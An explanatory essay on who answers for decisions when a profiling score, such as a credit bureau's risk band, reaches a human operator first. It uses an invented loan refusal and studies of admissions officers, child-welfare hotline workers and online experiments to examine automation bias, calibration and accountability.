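# Accountability when a profiling score precedes a human decision

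## How a score comes before a human decision

Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as her reliability as a borrower or her chances of finding work. Banks, welfare offices, employers, courts and border authorities all use it. In many of these places, a computer produces a score, and a loan clerk, caseworker, judge or border officer looks at it before making the final decision. The score, which may be a probability, a number on some scale, a risk band or a category, is the part of the profiling that reaches the human. When such a decision turns out to be wrong, it is often unclear who should answer for it, because several people and organisations shaped a decision that only one person signed.

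The operator is the person who sees the score and makes the final decision. The deploying organisation is the authority or company that employs or instructs the operator and uses the score in its decisions. The developer is whoever designs, trains or supplies the scoring system, and may be an outside company that sells scores. The affected person is the person the system scores and the operator makes a decision about.

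The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling in a very similar way. The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), from the Article 29 Working Party, an independent European advisory body on data protection, clarify the definition's scope. It covers "any form" of automated processing, so an activity can still be profiling when a human is involved. A business that counts its customers by age or sex only to get an overview is not profiling them, since it draws no conclusion about any individual.

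### A refused loan

In an invented case, a self-employed joiner asks her bank for €8,000 to replace her van. The clerk has her account history and fifteen minutes to talk to her. He learns that two months of low income followed a broken wrist, and that she has had steady orders since. He considers her reliable. But the bank also buys scores from an outside credit bureau, and her score is "high risk". He refuses the loan and signs the form.

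The clerk is the operator here, the bank is the deploying organisation, the bureau is the developer and the joiner is the affected person. Most of what led to the refusal happened before the joiner walked in.

### From old loans to one applicant

The bureau built the score from records of past borrowers. Its analysts first had to choose an outcome to predict, and because the records don't measure reliability directly, they needed a measurable substitute. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the standard example, in which "creditworthiness" becomes the probability of missing a payment on a loan. Suppose the bureau chose to predict whether a borrower would miss a payment within two years. A forgetful borrower who pays one instalment late and everything else on time would count as a failure, and one who keeps up the instalments by falling behind on the rent would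 count as a success.

These choices look technical, and people tend to treat them that way. For *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) spent six months doing fieldwork with a corporate data science team, whose projects included one on car loans. They found that staff negotiated the definition of the problem as they worked, seldom with ethics explicitly in mind. The study covered one team in one company, but the difficulty it describes is general. For example, an employer who wants "good" salespeople may settle for those with the highest predicted sales because sales figures are easy to monitor.

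A poor stand-in for the outcome that matters can do damage that the people using the score cannot notice. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan discuss a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that a healthcare system used to pick patients for extra care. The developers had predicted healthcare costs, apparently as a stand-in for healthcare needs. Black patients cost less than equally sick patients who were not black, so the algorithm underestimated how much they would benefit from the extra care. The usual conclusion is that the developers picked the wrong outcome to predict. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan add that if the healthcare system really wanted to cut costs, the outcome matched the goal, and the objection is to the goal itself. A nurse looking at one patient's score could not tell whether the problem was the choice of outcome or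 the goal.

Sometimes the developer cannot tell when the model is wrong either. Police forces use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, though arrests are a racially biased record of who commits them. If analysts build a model on arrest records and then test it on more of them, the test measures how well the model predicts arrests. Passi and Barocas point out that there is then no way to know when the model is wrong about crime itself.

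The bureau's analysts next decide which facts may count (open accounts, unpaid bills, time at the current address), and software works out which weights on those facts best predict a missed payment in the old records. A credit committee would once have argued over the criteria and how much each should matter. With a predictive model, most of the argument, if there is one, is about which outcome to predict, and the weights follow from the data. Programmers can also write a bank's existing rules into software, or fit a model to loan officers' past decisions. A model fitted to past decisions would estimate how a loan officer used to treat people like the joiner, not whether those people repaid.

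The bureau uses the joiner's own data only at this stage, when it looks up her values on the chosen variables and computes a probability of, say, 14 per cent. In the old records, about 14 in 100 borrowers with values like hers missed a payment. The number describes that group, and applying it to her assumes that she will behave as they did. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan make the same point with a highly skilled driver whose insurer charges her more because she owns a red sports car, a type of car with many accidents. The joiner's broken wrist is not among the bureau's variables, so it cannot affect the 14 per cent.

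A 14 per cent chance of a missed payment counts as "high risk" only if it is above a cut-off that someone has chosen. Data alone cannot settle the cut-off, because it also depends on what the errors cost. If a loan with a missed payment costs the bank nine times what a sound loan earns, lending breaks even at a probability of 10 per cent, because one bad loan in ten wipes out the profit on the other nine. If the bureau put the cut-off there, the joiner would be in the high-risk band. A lender that loses less on each bad loan could reasonably set the cut-off at 15 per cent, and the joiner, still at 14 per cent, would fall outside the band. Refusing 100 applicants exactly like her may be good business for the bank, but about 86 of them would never have missed a payment.

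### What reaches the clerk, and what he leaves behind

The bank decides how the score appears on the clerk's screen. He sees a red field with the words "high risk", but not the 14 per cent, the cut-off or the variables. The bank also gives him fifteen minutes for the case. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, lists time per case among the conditions that affect whether people simply follow a computed suggestion. The bank's staffing plan can therefore also affect whether the clerk simply follows the score.

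*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) formally describes how a score leads to a human decision, using an employment office as its example. A job-seeker has recorded features *X* and other characteristics *H* that the algorithm does not receive. From *X* the algorithm computes a prediction *P*, such as the probability of finding a job within three months, and from *P* a recommended treatment *T̃*, such as a training course. The operator looks at *P* and *T̃*, may also consider *H*, and chooses the actual treatment *T*. What happens to the job-seeker depends on *T* and on her real situation. *H* can include relevant facts such as a broken wrist, but it can also include race or gender, and prejudice about these may influence the operator's choice without the operator noticing.

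An organisation typically picks an algorithm to serve some wider aim, such as lower unemployment. If operators are free to choose any *T*, the organisation cannot control whether it achieves that aim. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that even if operators can override the score, meaning decide against it, in at most a small fraction *ε* of cases, there are situations in which the organisation picks the wrong algorithm unless it accounts for what they will do. Operators, in turn, could not serve the organisation's aims without knowing them, even if their predictions were perfect. In the researchers' experiment, which used a standard machine learning dataset rather than a working employment office, a limited number of overrides could change the results significantly. The bank's clerks therefore have some power in aggregate, even though each can do little with a red field and a quarter of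 an hour.

Last, the clerk records the decision on a form the bank designed, with boxes for the score, the decision, the date and a signature. Suppose the bank also requires a written reason when a clerk grants a loan to a "high risk" applicant, but not when he refuses. The clerk's opinion of the joiner is then not recorded. Her file looks the same as that of an applicant he thought hopeless, or one whose account history he never opened.

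| Party in the loan case | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau (developer) | Old records, variables, weights, the 14 per cent, error rates among past borrowers | The joiner in person; what the clerk did with the score |
| Bank (deploying organisation) | The risk band, its own instructions, the number of refusals, repayments on the loans it granted | The bureau's weights; the clerk's unrecorded opinion |
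| Clerk (operator) | "High risk", the account history, the joiner and her explanation | The 14 per cent, the cut-off, how often the band is wrong |
| Joiner (affected person) | Her own circumstances and the refusal | The score's make-up; that the clerk thought her reliable |

The clerk can see that his view differs from the score, but he has little basis for judging which is wrong.

### Advice, sorting and decision

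The same red field can play quite different parts in a bank, depending on what the bank tells its clerks to do with it.

The score can serve as advice to the person making the decision. A loan clerk, for example, weighs it against the applicant's account history and their conversation before deciding whether to grant the loan. The Article 29 Working Party gives an example of this in which a bank considers a mortgage applicant's credit score and adds meaningful human intervention before deciding.

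A score can also determine how closely staff examine each application. The bank might approve "low risk" applicants after a brief look and send "high risk" ones to a senior colleague for a long interview and extra documents. Organisations like to point out that the score itself doesn't decide who is refused. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) describes a tool that the UK Home Office used between 2015 and 2020 to put visa applicants into three risk levels, with nationality as one factor. Riskier applicants received more scrutiny. In response to a legal challenge, the Home Office said the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Yet applications from certain nationalities took longer and were more likely to end in refusal. The Home Office dropped the tool in August 2020, before any court had heard the case, so no judge ruled on that defence.

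The defence is a poor description of what the tool did to people, though it may have been accurate about who signed the refusals. To detect sham marriages, a later Home Office system gave couples who wished to marry a green or red rating. A red rating could lead to interviews, house visits and a delay of up to seventy days before anyone made a decision. Sorting also changes which cases an official sees. Under the rules for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who need no visa, software issues the authorisation when its checks find nothing. Only applications with a "hit" go to an official, so every file the official sees is already under suspicion.

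Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, argue that automated steps early in a process can rule out later outcomes even when a human takes part, and that focusing on the final step distracts from the earlier ones. In her review of their article, Hildebrandt (2022) considers the neglect of these earlier steps perhaps the most significant of the difficulties they raise. A clerk who carefully examines every application he receives has no say over which ones reach him or how they are labelled.

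Finally, the score can effectively be the decision. If the bank forbids its clerks to lend to anyone in the "high risk" band, or if they never do, the bureau's cut-off has already determined the outcome by the time a clerk signs. The Court of Justice of the European Union took roughly this view of a German credit bureau's score in December 2023, because the lender drew strongly on it.

The joiner's file does not show whether the clerk weighed the score and deferred to it, applied a stricter test that the bank reserves for people in the red band, or had no choice.

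### What it would mean to answer for the refusal

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is more useful here than the looser sense of the word, which often means good conduct in general. The actor can be an individual or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, an auditor, a parliament or a superior. Bovens was writing about European public institutions, but the definition isn't limited to them. A bank has fewer forums than a ministry, since no parliament questions it about a single loan, but it still has courts, regulators and often an ombudsman.

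If the joiner complains to an ombudsman, the bank has to explain the refusal. The ombudsman can ask why a sound account history counted for so little, and can find the answer inadequate. Bovens argues that accountability also requires the possibility of consequences, because this is what separates being held to account from handing over information with no commitment. Some writers disagree and think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens avoids the word "sanction" because many ombudsmen cannot formally impose one but are still good at obtaining redress. I think most people in the joiner's place would agree that his version suits her situation better, because an explanation that could have no consequences for the bank would leave her no better off.

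Transparency is therefore different from accountability. If the bureau published its variables and weights, a forum could ask better-informed questions, but publication alone would not oblige anyone to answer them.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or pay a penalty, and it can exist without moral blame. A court might order the bank to compensate the joiner even if no director had ever heard of her. Moral responsibility concerns blame, and depends on what a person knew and could do. Liability and moral responsibility can fall on different parties. The clerk, who never saw the 14 per cent, may deserve little blame, yet his manager may still call him in to explain. An analyst at the bureau who chose the outcome carelessly may deserve much more blame and never hear about the case.

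Bovens calls the underlying difficulty the problem of many hands, a phrase that goes back to the political theorist Dennis Thompson. Outsiders cannot easily work out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct. A forum can hold the organisation answerable as a single body, start with the person at the top, pick any member to answer for all, or judge each individual on their own contribution. Bovens finds the individual approach morally the most adequate, but it also needs the most information. In the loan case, the contributions include an outcome, a set of variables, a cut-off, a screen design and a fifteen-minute limit, spread over two companies.

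The joiner's file documents only one of these contributions, the clerk's. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn that software tends to disperse accountability because the decision seems to come from no one. A clerk's name on the form removes that impression, since there is now somebody to ask. But his signature doesn't show whether he studied the application and agreed with the refusal, disagreed but lacked the authority to lend, or spent only fifteen seconds on it.

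## What an operator can learn by comparing a score with their own view

The clerk's own view of the joiner doesn't match the red field, and he can't do anything sensible about the mismatch because he has no idea where it comes from.

An argument about operators in his position runs like this:

1. The operator sees the score but not the reasoning that produced it.
2. When the score and the operator's own view differ, the difference does not show which of them is wrong.
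3. The operator therefore cannot justify either following the score or overriding it by reference to the case.
4. So the final decision is not one that the operator can fully answer for.

Philosophers of medicine call the middle of this argument the reconciliation problem. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes a specialist who has settled on one treatment when a machine learning system recommends another. The specialist cannot question the system as they could a colleague, or trace how it got from the patient's data to its recommendation, so they reach a stalemate. Barot distinguishes understanding a score from evaluating it, and an operator has to do both. A one-page manual could help the clerk understand the score by telling him that "high risk" means a chance of a missed payment above 10 per cent. To evaluate the score, he would usually have to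 reproduce the inference behind it.

The third step is easy to overstate, because the clerk does have reasons for his own view (a sound account history, a healed wrist, steady orders) and could give them to an ombudsman. But he has no reason to think they outweigh whatever turned the field red. His position is even odder if he refuses the loan, because every reason he knows of supports granting it.

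The score and the clerk may also differ without either being wrong. At 14 per cent the joiner will probably pay on time, as the clerk also thinks, so they may differ only because of where someone set the cut-off. In *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, a study of AI in a clinical pathway, pathologists distinguish a discrepancy (a difference of professional opinion) from an error (a failure to meet a standard). *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a system recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a patient with a small clot and a history of bleeding, while the doctor would rather wait and watch. Clinical guidelines allow both, and the doctor might choose a short course of treatment instead. The clerk could similarly offer €4,000 instead of €8,000, if the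 bank's form allows it.

### What the averages imply

It helps to put numbers on the simplest case, where one side is right and the other wrong. Suppose half of all applicants would repay and half would not. The score is right about 80 per cent of them and the clerk, judging on his own, is right about 70 per cent, and each is as accurate on good borrowers as on bad ones. Suppose also that their judgments are independent, so the clerk is no more likely to go wrong on the applicants the score gets wrong than on the rest. In 100 cases, this is what happens on average:

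| | Clerk right | Clerk wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Score right | 56 | 24 |
| Score wrong | 14 | 6 |

They disagree in 38 cases, and the score is right in 24 of those, or about 63 per cent. A clerk who knows only the averages should therefore follow the score whenever they disagree. He will then be right in 80 cases out of 100, the same result the bank would get from the score alone. If he instead overrode the score in ten of the 38 disagreements, picked at random to show independence, he would on average get two or three more cases wrong.

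This assumes the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. If turning away a good borrower were more than about 1.7 times as bad as lending to a bad one, the clerk should lend whenever he trusts an applicant in the red band.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, defines AI Preemptionism as the view that a reliable system's output should replace the user's own reasons rather than be added to them. The usual defence is that if the system has a record of being right more often than you are, mixing in your own judgment can only make the result less accurate. The numbers above are a small example of that argument.

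Agreement is more informative. The clerk and the score agree in 62 cases and are right in 56 of them, about 90 per cent. But that figure holds only if the clerk made up his own mind. If he always copied the score, they would agree in all 100 cases and be right in 80, so his agreement would add nothing. If he copied it half the time and judged for himself the other half, they would be right in about 84 per cent of the cases where they agreed. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, see the same danger in medicine, where a physician who gets the machine's diagnosis first could work backwards to one that fits it. Experiments can measure how often operators copy the score.

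Kempt and Nagel propose that a physician who disagrees with the machine should consult another physician. In the loan example, a second clerk, also right 70 per cent of the time and independent of both the first clerk and the score, could settle the 38 disagreements. That would raise the number of correct decisions from 80 to about 83. The gain is small and takes a colleague's time in more than a third of cases. It would be smaller still if the second clerk read the same account history and made the same mistakes.

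Another problem with following the more accurate party is that accuracy depends on which people are counted. Hatherley points out that whether a doctor or a system is more accurate can depend on whether they are compared across the whole population, a local community or patients with a particular disease, and that there is no obvious reason to prefer one comparison. Suppose one applicant in five is self-employed, and the score is right about 60 per cent of them and 85 per cent of everyone else, which averages 80 per cent. If the clerk is right 70 per cent of the time in both groups, then he is right in about 61 per cent of his disagreements with the score over self-employed applicants. The advice to follow the score is therefore sound for the bank's applicants as a whole but wrong for people like the joiner. But she is also a tradesperson with a sound account, and the figures for that smaller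 group might favour the score again.

### Facts the score may or may not contain

The most natural objection to the argument is that the clerk knows something the bureau doesn't. Lange accepts this kind of objection. He treats the output of a reliable system as one reason among others, which users should normally follow unless the question lies outside the domain in which the system was validated, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. A clerk looking at a red field has little chance of checking the first three exceptions, but the fourth seems to apply to the case of the broken wrist.

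The wrist justifies an override, though, only if it bears on whether the joiner will miss a payment and the score doesn't already reflect it. Suppose she left a phone bill unpaid while she couldn't work. The bureau has a record of the unpaid bill, and the clerk sees a failed debit in her account history. He takes the debit as a second bad sign, although it is the same event. Say her risk would be about 7.5 per cent without the unpaid bill, which doubles the odds and gives the bureau's 14 per cent. If the clerk starts from the score and doubles the odds again for the failed debit, he counts the bill twice and arrives at about 25 per cent, which makes a borderline applicant look hopeless.

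He can make the same mistake in her favour. The wrist matters because it explains the unpaid bill and makes it a poor guide to next year. But if the bureau never received the bill, or gave it almost no weight, the bill did not count against her, and the explanation is no reason to lower the score. Whether the wrist is a good ground for an override depends on what went into the score, which the clerk does not know. Lange describes the opposite danger, that users impressed by a system's record may assume it has already taken their reasons into account. A clerk who assumes this will leave the wrist out of his decision, so it will not be considered at all.

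Showing him the factors behind the score would help. If the screen listed "unpaid bill, March", he would know that the wrist added something and the failed debit did not. He might also spot a mistake, such as a bill that belonged to another customer with the same surname. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that a decision-maker should, by its own standards, reverse a decision for reasons that include incorrect data about the person and neglected evidence that would overturn the decision.

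They are much less impressed by the usual software explanations, which show how a prediction would change if the inputs changed. In their example, an explanation shows an applicant's chances improving as she asks for a larger loan. This strange result may well reveal a fault in the model, but they show that it is evidence only of an error somewhere among applicants with similar values. Her own refusal could still be correct. The explanation also has to be faithful to what the system did. Barot describes a study by Jin and colleagues of a model that diagnosed clinical cases from images, often with high accuracy, but gave flawed reasons for correct answers. A clerk who relied on such reasons could reject a correct score because its explanation was flawed.

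The list of factors helps the clerk only if it is accurate and specific enough to compare with what he knows. Whether the law entitles anyone to such a list is a separate question.

### Knowing when one is sure

An experienced clerk might reply that his 70 per cent accuracy is an average over easy and hard applicants, and that he can tell them apart. Suppose he is sure of himself in half of his cases and right in 90 per cent of those, but right in only 50 per cent of the rest. He is then well calibrated, meaning that his confidence matches how often he is right. It seems that he should override the score when he is sure and follow it otherwise.

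Whether this works depends on something he cannot see. Here are two banks with the same clerk and the same average accuracy for the score:

| Percentage right | Clerk | Score at bank A | Score at bank B |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the clerk is sure | 90 | 80 | 98 |
| When he is unsure | 50 | 80 | 62 |
| Overall | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| If he overrides only when sure | – | 85 | 76 |

He is equally honest with himself at both banks. At bank A his confidence is useful, and he and the score together do better than either alone. At bank B he is mostly sure about applicants who are easy to judge, for the model as well as for people. When the score contradicts him there, the score is right at least five times out of six, and his overrides make the bank's decisions worse than if it had used the score alone.

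Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove a general version of this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. When two or more parties each give calibrated probabilities, any fixed rule for turning those probabilities into a yes or no will in some situations do worse than the least accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same party. This applies both to averaging the probabilities and to following whoever is more confident. Such rules can fail because a party's predictions of 95 per cent may be calibrated over all cases but far from calibrated in the cases where the other party disagrees.

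The theorem covers only the worst case, so it can't be used to estimate how often real clerks are in the same position as the clerk at bank B. It also has an exception, because a party who is calibrated and completely certain can safely overrule the other. A clerk could therefore be left to catch only obvious errors, such as a score for the wrong person. Without that certainty, Peng and colleagues suggest that success depends on independent predictions or on data about how both parties' predictions relate to each other and to the outcomes. The clerk can't gather such data alone from what is on his screen, but the bank could collect it by recording his view before he sees the score and later comparing both with repayments.

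### Learning from outcomes

People learn when to trust a tool if they can see how its answers turn out. Barot describes experiments by Mozannar and colleagues in which people worked with a model that answered questions about passages of text. After training on chosen examples, including some where the model was confident and wrong, people were better at deciding when to leave a question to the model. Every question in those experiments had a known answer, but when a loan is refused, nobody will ever find out whether the joiner would have repaid it.

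On the earlier assumptions, a clerk who always follows the score for 1,000 applicants will lend to the 500 in the low-risk band, of whom 400 will repay and 100 won't. He will refuse the 500 in the high-risk band, although 100 of them would have repaid. Half of the score's 200 mistakes are too lenient and half too harsh, but the bank will only ever see the lenient ones, so a clerk who learns from this experience will become stricter.

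A loan clerk who overrides a score sees the outcome only when he overrides it to lend. Even then, he will have picked the applicants he liked best from the high-risk band, so he learns little about the rest. If he refuses people in the low-risk band, he never finds out whether they would have repaid. A judge who keeps a defendant in custody has the same difficulty, since nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. To learn from experience when the score is wrong, the clerk needs to see outcomes for the kinds of applicants he would normally refuse as well as those he would accept. A bank could arrange this by lending to a few high-risk applicants chosen at random and accepting some losses.

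The system must also stay the same long enough for users to learn when to rely on it. Hatherley notes that developers update models as the world changes, so two people with identical data can get different results if one is scored before an update and the other after. Users who had learned when to rely on the old version have to learn again, and in the meantime people and system together can perform much worse. If the bureau adjusts its weights in June, the clerk's screen will look the same, but his experience from May may mislead him.

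### Laboratory values and expert witnesses

Doctors act on laboratory values every day without knowing how the analyser works. If they can answer for their decisions, it may seem that the clerk can too. One patient interviewed for *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* similarly said that a recommendation from the technology was just data, like a heart monitor reading or a blood test, and not a second opinion.

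A clerk reading a credit score is less able to judge it than a doctor reading a potassium level. The doctor knows what the analyser measured, what range is normal and what can distort the result, such as damaged blood cells in the sample, which can raise the reading. If the number is surprising, she can take another sample, whereas a clerk who requested the score again would get the same result. The analyser also measures only potassium, so the doctor can combine the reading with the patient's age and symptoms without counting them twice. A credit score already combines several facts, and the clerk may count some of them again because he knows them himself.

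A judge hearing an expert witness is more like the clerk, because the judge usually knows less about the subject than the witness does. *The Deception of Certainty* connects disagreement between a physician and an opaque system with the "novice/two-expert problem", the philosopher Alvin Goldman's name for a layperson's difficulty in choosing between experts who contradict each other. Courts partly address this difficulty by letting lawyers cross-examine the witness.

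If the bureau's analyst had to testify about the joiner, a lawyer could ask whether the unpaid bill counted and whether the joiner's broken wrist that month would matter. The analyst might admit that the injury would lower the estimate, or reply that people who miss bills because of injury default as often as others who miss bills. Either answer gives the judge something about this case to cite when accepting or rejecting the evidence. Cross-examination lets someone without the expertise test a conclusion, although a confident witness can be wrong and still do well. The clerk can't test the score this way because there is no one to ask.

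The clerk could tell his manager that he followed the score because it is right more often than he is. On average that may be a good reason, but it applies equally to every applicant in the red band, and the bank, not the clerk, should have the figures to defend it. Pozzi and colleagues hold that accountability requires being able to reconstruct the reasons for a decision, so that one can answer to the patient. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, similarly hold that a person needs the skill and knowledge to understand and question a system before anyone can hold them responsible, and note that organisations expect staff to check suggestions they may only partly understand. The clerk can answer for whether he read the account history, listened to the joiner and reported what she told him about her wrist, but he can't explain why none of it was enough.

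## What people do when they are shown a score

A clerk who cannot tell whether a score is wrong can still open the account history and ask about the broken wrist, or he can look only at the red field. Studies of operators in admissions offices, courts and a child-welfare hotline have found much more varied behavior than one would expect from the usual warning about trusting computers.

That warning concerns automation bias, the tendency to follow a computed output without enough checking, or to miss what it does not flag. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) describe two kinds of resulting error in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. The clerk makes an error of commission if he refuses the joiner because of the red field without opening her account history. He makes an error of omission if he lends to someone with a green field and misses three returned payments in the account because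 nothing on the screen pointed to them. A clerk who reads the file and then follows the score because it is right more often than he is does not show automation bias, since he has done what checking he can.

Anchoring, or starting from a number one has seen and adjusting too little, can affect even a careful reader. A clerk who would have put the joiner's risk at 5 per cent might settle on 10 after seeing the bureau's 14 per cent.

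Selective adherence means following a score when it fits a prior belief and discounting it when it doesn't. A clerk who thinks self-employed people are unreliable might accept every red field for a self-employed applicant but look for reasons to dismiss one for a salaried applicant. In experiments with predictions of teachers' performance, participants tended to follow a low prediction when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference, and there was no evidence of automation bias.

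People can also give a score less weight than its track record justifies. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, and it often starts after someone sees the algorithm make a mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which people knowingly gave up some accuracy for some control over the output.

Researchers cannot tell from one signed refusal which of these tendencies, if any, influenced the clerk. To find out, they need to know what similar operators decide about similar people when the score is different or absent.

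### Two scores for the same applicant

Assigning good and bad scores at random to test their effect on operators would be unfair to real applicants, because the researchers would be deliberately making some people's scores worse. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a study at a highly selective US university. They trained two models on the university's past admissions decisions, using the same method and variables. One model was trained on a single year of applications and the other on two. Each model turned an applicant's predicted chance of admission into a score from 1 to 10.

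The two models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores to 73 per cent of the 19,545 applicants in the 2022 round. Where the scores differed, the gap averaged about two points. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, and didn't know which model had produced it.

Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, the university admitted about 4.4 per cent of those whose higher score was shown and 4.0 per cent of those whose lower score was shown. If the choice of score had no effect, a difference at least this large (0.42 percentage points) would still appear about one time in five (p = 0.21). The effect also did not grow steadily as the two scores moved further apart. If the officers had simply followed the score they saw, or anchored strongly on it, showing the higher score should have helped applicants much more.

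The result is weaker evidence that the score had no effect at all. Lee and colleagues can rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point, but only 4 per cent of applicants get in, so an effect of that size would change an applicant's chances by a quarter. They also cannot tell whether the officers gave the score little weight or took it seriously but ignored small differences in it.

These officers were experienced and had recommendation letters that the models never received. The university offered the score as a rough guide to which files deserved early attention, and no score led automatically to an admission or a rejection. A loan clerk who sees a red field and has fifteen minutes to decide is in a different position, and Lee and colleagues warn that their result may not hold where scores are closely tied to decisions.

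### A fault in a child-welfare score

An older study of a working system comes closer to testing whether operators catch wrong scores. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, using records of the family's contacts with welfare, the courts and health services. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the screen shows a "mandatory" flag, but a worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

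The county later found that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had shown some workers the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers did, using 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017.

The tool changed decisions. Before August 2016, workers investigated 58 per cent of the reports that would have earned a flag, and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent. But they were less likely to act on a mistaken flag. They investigated 57 per cent of the reports that the screen flagged by mistake, compared with 66 per cent of all the reports it flagged.

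Call workers were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30 per cent of the rest. After visiting the investigated families, social workers accepted for services more than half of those whose scores were too low and 15 per cent of the others in that range, which suggests that the call workers had noticed a real difference. Whether a score was too high made much less difference to the call workers' decisions, except in the top range. Families in the middle of the scale whose scores were too high therefore benefited less from having a human decide.

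Workers could have investigated more of the understated cases without detecting the fault. A worker who ignored the score and read the records, for example, would have done so because the correct score and the records rest on many of the same facts. But the rise from 58 to 71 per cent shows that workers did not ignore the tool altogether. They probably relied on the call and the records as well as the score, which protected them from its errors.

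They could do this because they could still open the original records, which held the correct information. They had also learned the job before they had the tool, and nobody knows whether staff who had never worked without a score would do as well. The screen did not list the inputs behind the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list might have helped workers spot the false zeros, but might also have discouraged them from opening the original records. The bank clerk could likewise leave the file unopened if his screen listed "unpaid bill, March" and he assumed the list covered everything in the file.

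### Forty cases and no other information

Controlled experiments have had more discouraging results. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, by Green and Chen, reports on trials from March 2019 in which 1,156 people assessed criminal defendants and 732 assessed borrowers. All were US workers on an online platform rather than judges or loan officers. Each read 40 short profiles of real people and estimated the chance that a defendant would be rearrested or miss court before trial, or that a borrower would default.

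The researchers knew what had happened in every case and paid participants for accuracy. An estimate earned 1 minus the square of its distance from the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An estimate of 30 per cent for a borrower who repaid therefore earned 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, and the same estimate for one who defaulted earned 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. These were the averages:

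| Condition | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Participant, no score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Participant, score shown | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Participant estimates first, then sees the score and can revise | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Participant, score shown, outcome revealed after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Seeing the score made people more accurate, though they still did worse than the model alone. They did best when they had to give their own estimate before seeing the score. Part of that gain came from practice, because seeing the model's answers to earlier cases also improved their first estimates. All these differences are small. A participant who answered "50 per cent" every time would have earned 0.75 for accuracy, the same as the average for people who judged defendants without a score. Answering "30 per cent" every time, which is close to how often these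 defendants were rearrested or missed court, would have earned about 0.78.

Participants also couldn't tell how accurate the score was. Each saw a different set of 40 cases, so the model did better for some participants than for others, but their ratings of its accuracy didn't match its actual performance in any condition. More confident participants were no more accurate. Green and Chen found only one of ten combinations of condition and setting in which participants relied more on the score in the cases where it did well. In that combination, participants assessing borrowers could see which factors had raised or lowered the score, but these explanations didn't make their estimates more accurate.

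The design gave participants little chance to do better than the model. The loan profiles contained exactly the seven facts that the model used, and the defendant profiles added only race and gender, so participants couldn't learn anything else about a case. The hotline workers had the phone call and the full records, so they could know things that the displayed score did not reflect.

Surprisingly, participants who learned each outcome did worse than those who saw the score without outcomes, though the feedback should have helped them learn when to trust the score. Among those assessing defendants, 43 per cent of first estimates matched the score, but only 26 per cent of later ones did. Many moved their estimates towards 0 or 100. A risk score of 30 per cent looks wrong whether or not the defendant gets into trouble. Training on chosen examples did help people in the experiments by Mozannar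 and colleagues, but seeing outcomes one at a time seems to have a different effect. A bank that only told its clerks who had repaid might make them worse at using the score.

### When the score moves people unequally

Green and Chen also measured how much the score influenced people's estimates. They calculated how far each participant who saw the score had moved towards it from the average estimate of those who didn't, as a fraction of the distance between that average and the score. If people who saw no score put a defendant's risk at 30 per cent on average and the score is 50 per cent, an estimate of 40 per cent means an influence of 0.5.

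When the score was higher than the unaided estimate, its average influence was 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. For example, if both defendants had a score of 50 per cent, participants would raise their estimate of the black defendant's risk from 30 to 40 per cent and the white defendant's from 30 to about 32. This pattern is consistent with selective adherence. When participants gave their own estimate first, the difference in influence fell from 0.38 to 0.07.

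Professional judges have shown a similar pattern. Research by Albright, described by Lee and colleagues, examined a Kentucky bail reform that attached a recommended default to each defendant's risk score. Judges were more likely to override the default with harsher conditions for black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Some of the racial gap also came from differences between courts. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, so defendants there were more likely to benefit from a recommendation of release.

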